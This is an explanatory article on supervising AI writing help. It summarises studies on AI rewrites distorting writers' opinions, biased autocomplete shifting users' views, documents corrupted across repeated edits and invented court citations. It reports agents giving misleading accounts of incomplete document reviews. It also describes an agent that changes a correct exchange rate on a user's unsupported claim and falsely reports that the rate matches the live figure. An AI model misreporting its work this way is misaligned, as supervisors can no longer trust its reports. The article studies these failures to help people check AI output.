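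More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Writers had said they would welcome seeming clearer but would mostly object to seeming more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues call all these differences distortions, which may be too strong. They compared the AI's paragraph with the writer's own paragraph, not with the writer's actual opinion. Someone with a firm opinion who writes hesitantly will seem more extreme once the hesitation is removed, and that impression could be more accurate. The writers are the best judges of that, and they usually approved the AI's text. But they couldn't see how strangers would read it, so their approval doesn't settle whether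 the new impression was accurate.

The differences were smaller when the AI had more input from the writer. Across the 20 traits scored from 0 to 100, readers' impressions moved by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only a number for the writer's agreement, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. The developer therefore probably kept more control of her email by drafting it first.

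Most of these writers had no stake in the result, and someone whose job depends on a text might edit more carefully. The models were leading models in mid-2025 and are now old.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

A writing tool can also affect what its user believes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with the side it argued.

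Many of the same researchers have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some saw suggested phrases favouring the tests as they typed, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began.

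People who saw the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of those with the tool accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, they may have differed from the others to begin with. But people who refuse every pro-testing suggestion are more likely to oppose testing, which would make the shift harder to detect.

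In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side among people who wrote with the AI, but not among those who wrote without it.

People should change their minds in response to good arguments, but these writers saw arguments for only one side and mostly didn't realise it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from those an opinionated assistant suggested. A writer can judge every suggestion sensibly and still end up with a one-sided essay, because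 she never considers the arguments the tool left out.

All these assistants were biased on purpose. An ordinary tool may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different subjects. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured opinions only over a short period, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

### Why warnings don't help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, is quoted as saying "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

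Röttger and colleagues got the same result with a different kind of warning. In a new group of 669 writers, some had to click through a message before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. The message told them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited no more often than those who saw no message, and preferred the AI's version about as often.

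A likely reason is that such warnings are too general to act on. A writer who knows that AI text tends to be more extreme still has to find the sentence that overstates her opinion. If the tool highlighted each place where it had removed a "may" or a "some", she would know what to check, though neither team tested this.

Röttger and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the tool itself. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had little effect, and the small difference could be due to chance. They then used readers' ratings to train a system that picks, from several AI drafts, the one readers would find closest in extremity to the writer's own text. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen drafts also made them seem less confident and clear. A company that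 wants people to keep using its writing tool therefore has little incentive to make this change.

Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help. He may still prefer the AI's version, as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did after writing their own, but he has a record of what he thought to compare with the finished text.

### When everyone's writing sounds alike

AI help also makes different people's texts more similar. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than their ratings of the unassisted ones on 22 of 29 measures, partly because the tool changed weak writing most. Confidence ratings rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unconfident, but by only 2.6 for those who already seemed very confident. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural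 Nuances* (2024) describes a cultural version of the same effect.

Writing tools may help somebody who struggles with written English get a fairer hearing for a complaint or a job application. The losses fall mostly on readers, who can no longer learn much about an applicant from how well she writes.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared peer reviews of the same papers at a large AI conference in 2026, where a detection tool had classified 21% of all reviews as AI-generated. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were one point higher on average, and these reviews focused less on whether the research was clear and significant. The AI may not be the only cause, because reviewers who let it write for them may also read the papers less carefully.

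An editor who sees fifty emails or reviews can detect sameness that a person checking only one can't, because each text may be good by itself. Sameness hardly matters in the developer's refund email, and she doesn't need to decline a standard apology just because other shops use it too.

### Documents that an AI edits many times

Checking gets harder when an AI edits a long document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and music notation. To detect damage without having people read every version, the study used pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference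 in content was a change nobody had asked for.

Each run had ten such pairs, or 20 edits. For each field, the researchers wrote a scoring program that compared the content and ignored harmless differences. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but 800 g does not. They defined a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points within one pair of edits.

| | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by edit 2 | By edit 20 |
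|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

These three models, the best in the test, lost about 25 points on average by the end, while the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25-point loss as corrupting 25% of a document's content. That is only roughly right, because the score weights some parts of a document more than others. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients count for 40% of the score however few words they take up.

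How the damage is distributed matters more to a supervisor than the average. Critical failures caused more than 80% of these models' losses, while many other edits were almost perfect. A good start was only limited reassurance, because between a third (Gemini) and almost half (GPT-5.4) of the runs with no critical failure in the first two edits had one later. Someone who carefully checks only the first two edits will miss most of the failures.

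Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the leading ones mostly kept it but made it wrong. Those errors are harder to notice, because a missing page is more obvious than a wrong figure in a table of the right size. Models also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 750 words and 59.9 on documents about ten times as long. Giving the GPT models tools for reading and editing files also lowered their scores, though Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up that a commercial product might improve on.

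The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. A developer who has learned to trust an agent with Python could easily trust it too much with a contract.

The test is harsher than most office work in some ways. Few people send a document through 20 large reorganisations without looking at it, and they don't usually need to undo each one. Today's best models probably do better than those tested, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months and newer models have appeared since. But they would have to improve a lot before nobody needed to check their work.

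An ordinary comparison program that lists every changed line is more reliable than asking the agent whether it read everything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave six models sets of documents to review. The agents read more when told to share the work among subagents, but their accounts of incomplete reviews were still misleading. The developer should keep the original, ask for one change at a time and look at the list of changed lines after each.

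Overriding a tool can also damage a document. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when a user tells them that correct work contains a mistake. In one task, a user claimed that an approved exchange rate of 0.92 had moved to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the rate and reported that it now matched the live figure, although the only evidence was the user's message. The paper found that the model admitted an error and then made a harmful correction in 35% of its runs. Before telling a tool to correct a fact, the supervisor should check that her version is right.

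### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a clear duty to check what they file, yet the best-known failures to review AI output come from court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case about a passenger's injury on a flight, the passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz did the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the decisions because he trusted Schwartz. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer that it was. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up.

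In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He ruled that using AI is not improper in itself, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cited decisions after others had questioned them. Looking up the cases in a legal database would have taken minutes. The two checks the lawyers did make, asking the model again and trusting a colleague, produced no new evidence.

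The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would protect other lawyers from the same mistake, a hope he later called naive (Willison, 2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations. An early-2026 version listed 1,352 cases. According to the legal technology company Vaquill, the list had grown to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

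UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which specialised legal tools that look up documents before answering still made things up at rates of 17% to 33%. If each answer had a 17% chance of containing made-up material, independently of the others, a lawyer who used ten answers would have an 84% chance of at least one containing it. The library also describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately. Such a rule helps only if the person signing the filing looks up those authorities.

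In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on a system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic at the University of Sydney had noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. The corrected version removed invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The government department said the recommendations still stood, but readers might reasonably trust them less, since they can't tell which other parts nobody checked.

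These cases can't show how often review fails. If a lawyer spots an invented citation and deletes it, there is no ruling to add to the list. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI either, so the 2,184 cases could be a tiny share of them or a worrying one. The increase may reflect more use of AI, judges who now look for invented cases, or both. Charlotin also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

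The list probably also gives a misleading picture of which errors matter most. An opposing lawyer can prove within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but if a tool has slightly overstated what a real case decided, the error is much harder to prove and may never appear in any database.

### Measuring how well people review AI text

The acceptance rate is an even worse measure of how well staff supervise AI for writing than for code, though companies will probably start with it. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left 77% of the AI's paragraphs unchanged, but without a right answer, we can't tell how many they should have changed. A writer who accepts no suggestions may also have adopted the tool's opinion, as some participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study did.

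Edit distance looks more precise. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single characters that someone must add, remove or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose the developer's email contains this sentence:

*We will not charge you for the duplicate order.*

Here are two versions that a writing tool might return:

| Edited sentence | Edit distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
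| We won't charge you for the duplicate order. | 5 | None |
| We will now charge you for the duplicate order. | 1 | Reverses the promise |

The harmful edit replaces one of the sentence's 47 characters, leaving 98% of the sentence unchanged. In a 1,500-character email, the same edit would leave 99.9% of the text unchanged. If a manager asked staff to review only heavily edited texts, they would not review this one.

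Edit distance fails in the same way when it measures the supervisor's changes. If the developer notices the mistake and changes "now" back to "not", she has prevented a disaster with an edit distance of 1. A colleague who rewrites the greeting and misses the mistake scores much higher. Laban and colleagues also tried more sophisticated general measures, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge how similar two documents were, but none accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in their specialised scores.

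An AI suggestion can influence a writer who doesn't copy it. Similarity between the suggestion and the final text can show this influence if there is a baseline for comparison. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people do two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They then measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion, including texts whose writers had never seen it.

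| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Writers who hadn't seen it | Writers who had |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Grammar and word forms | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

Text by people who saw the suggestion had a similarity to it in meaning of 0.676, compared with 0.642 for people who never saw it. The difference could be due to chance, and everybody was writing about the same story, so the higher score does not by itself show heavy borrowing. Tone changed the most, and writers are unlikely to notice that. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said they took direction from it and only ten mentioned its wording.

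The effects were clearest when the AI gave a complete answer and weaker when it gave an outline. The experiment used each format for a different task, so the task could explain the difference. All the suggestions were accurate, so the experiment measured influence and couldn't measure over-reliance. Welzel and Vincent regard influence as a concern mainly when writers don't know about it, when it defeats the purpose of the task, as in an exam, or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks.

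They also built an editor that shows these similarities as bars beside the text while a person writes, and watched four students use it. One student tried to lower the bars, while another decided they could rely on the AI more. The students said the editor made them more aware of how they used AI, but a study of four people can't show whether it improves anyone's writing. The editor could also reward superficial changes, because replacing the AI's words with synonyms lowers the bar for shared words even if the writer hasn't thought any further about whether the claim is true.

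Planted errors test reviewers more directly. A team can take 40 AI-edited texts that it has already checked, insert an invented reference into 10, reverse the meaning of a statement in another 10, and leave 20 unchanged. Without the unchanged texts, a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

The team should count invented references and reversed meanings separately. If a reviewer catches nine of the invented references and two of the reversed meanings, her overall score of 55% doesn't show that she checks sources well but needs to compare the text with the original draft. The team can't test her judgement of style this way, because it would first have to agree on what counts as an error.
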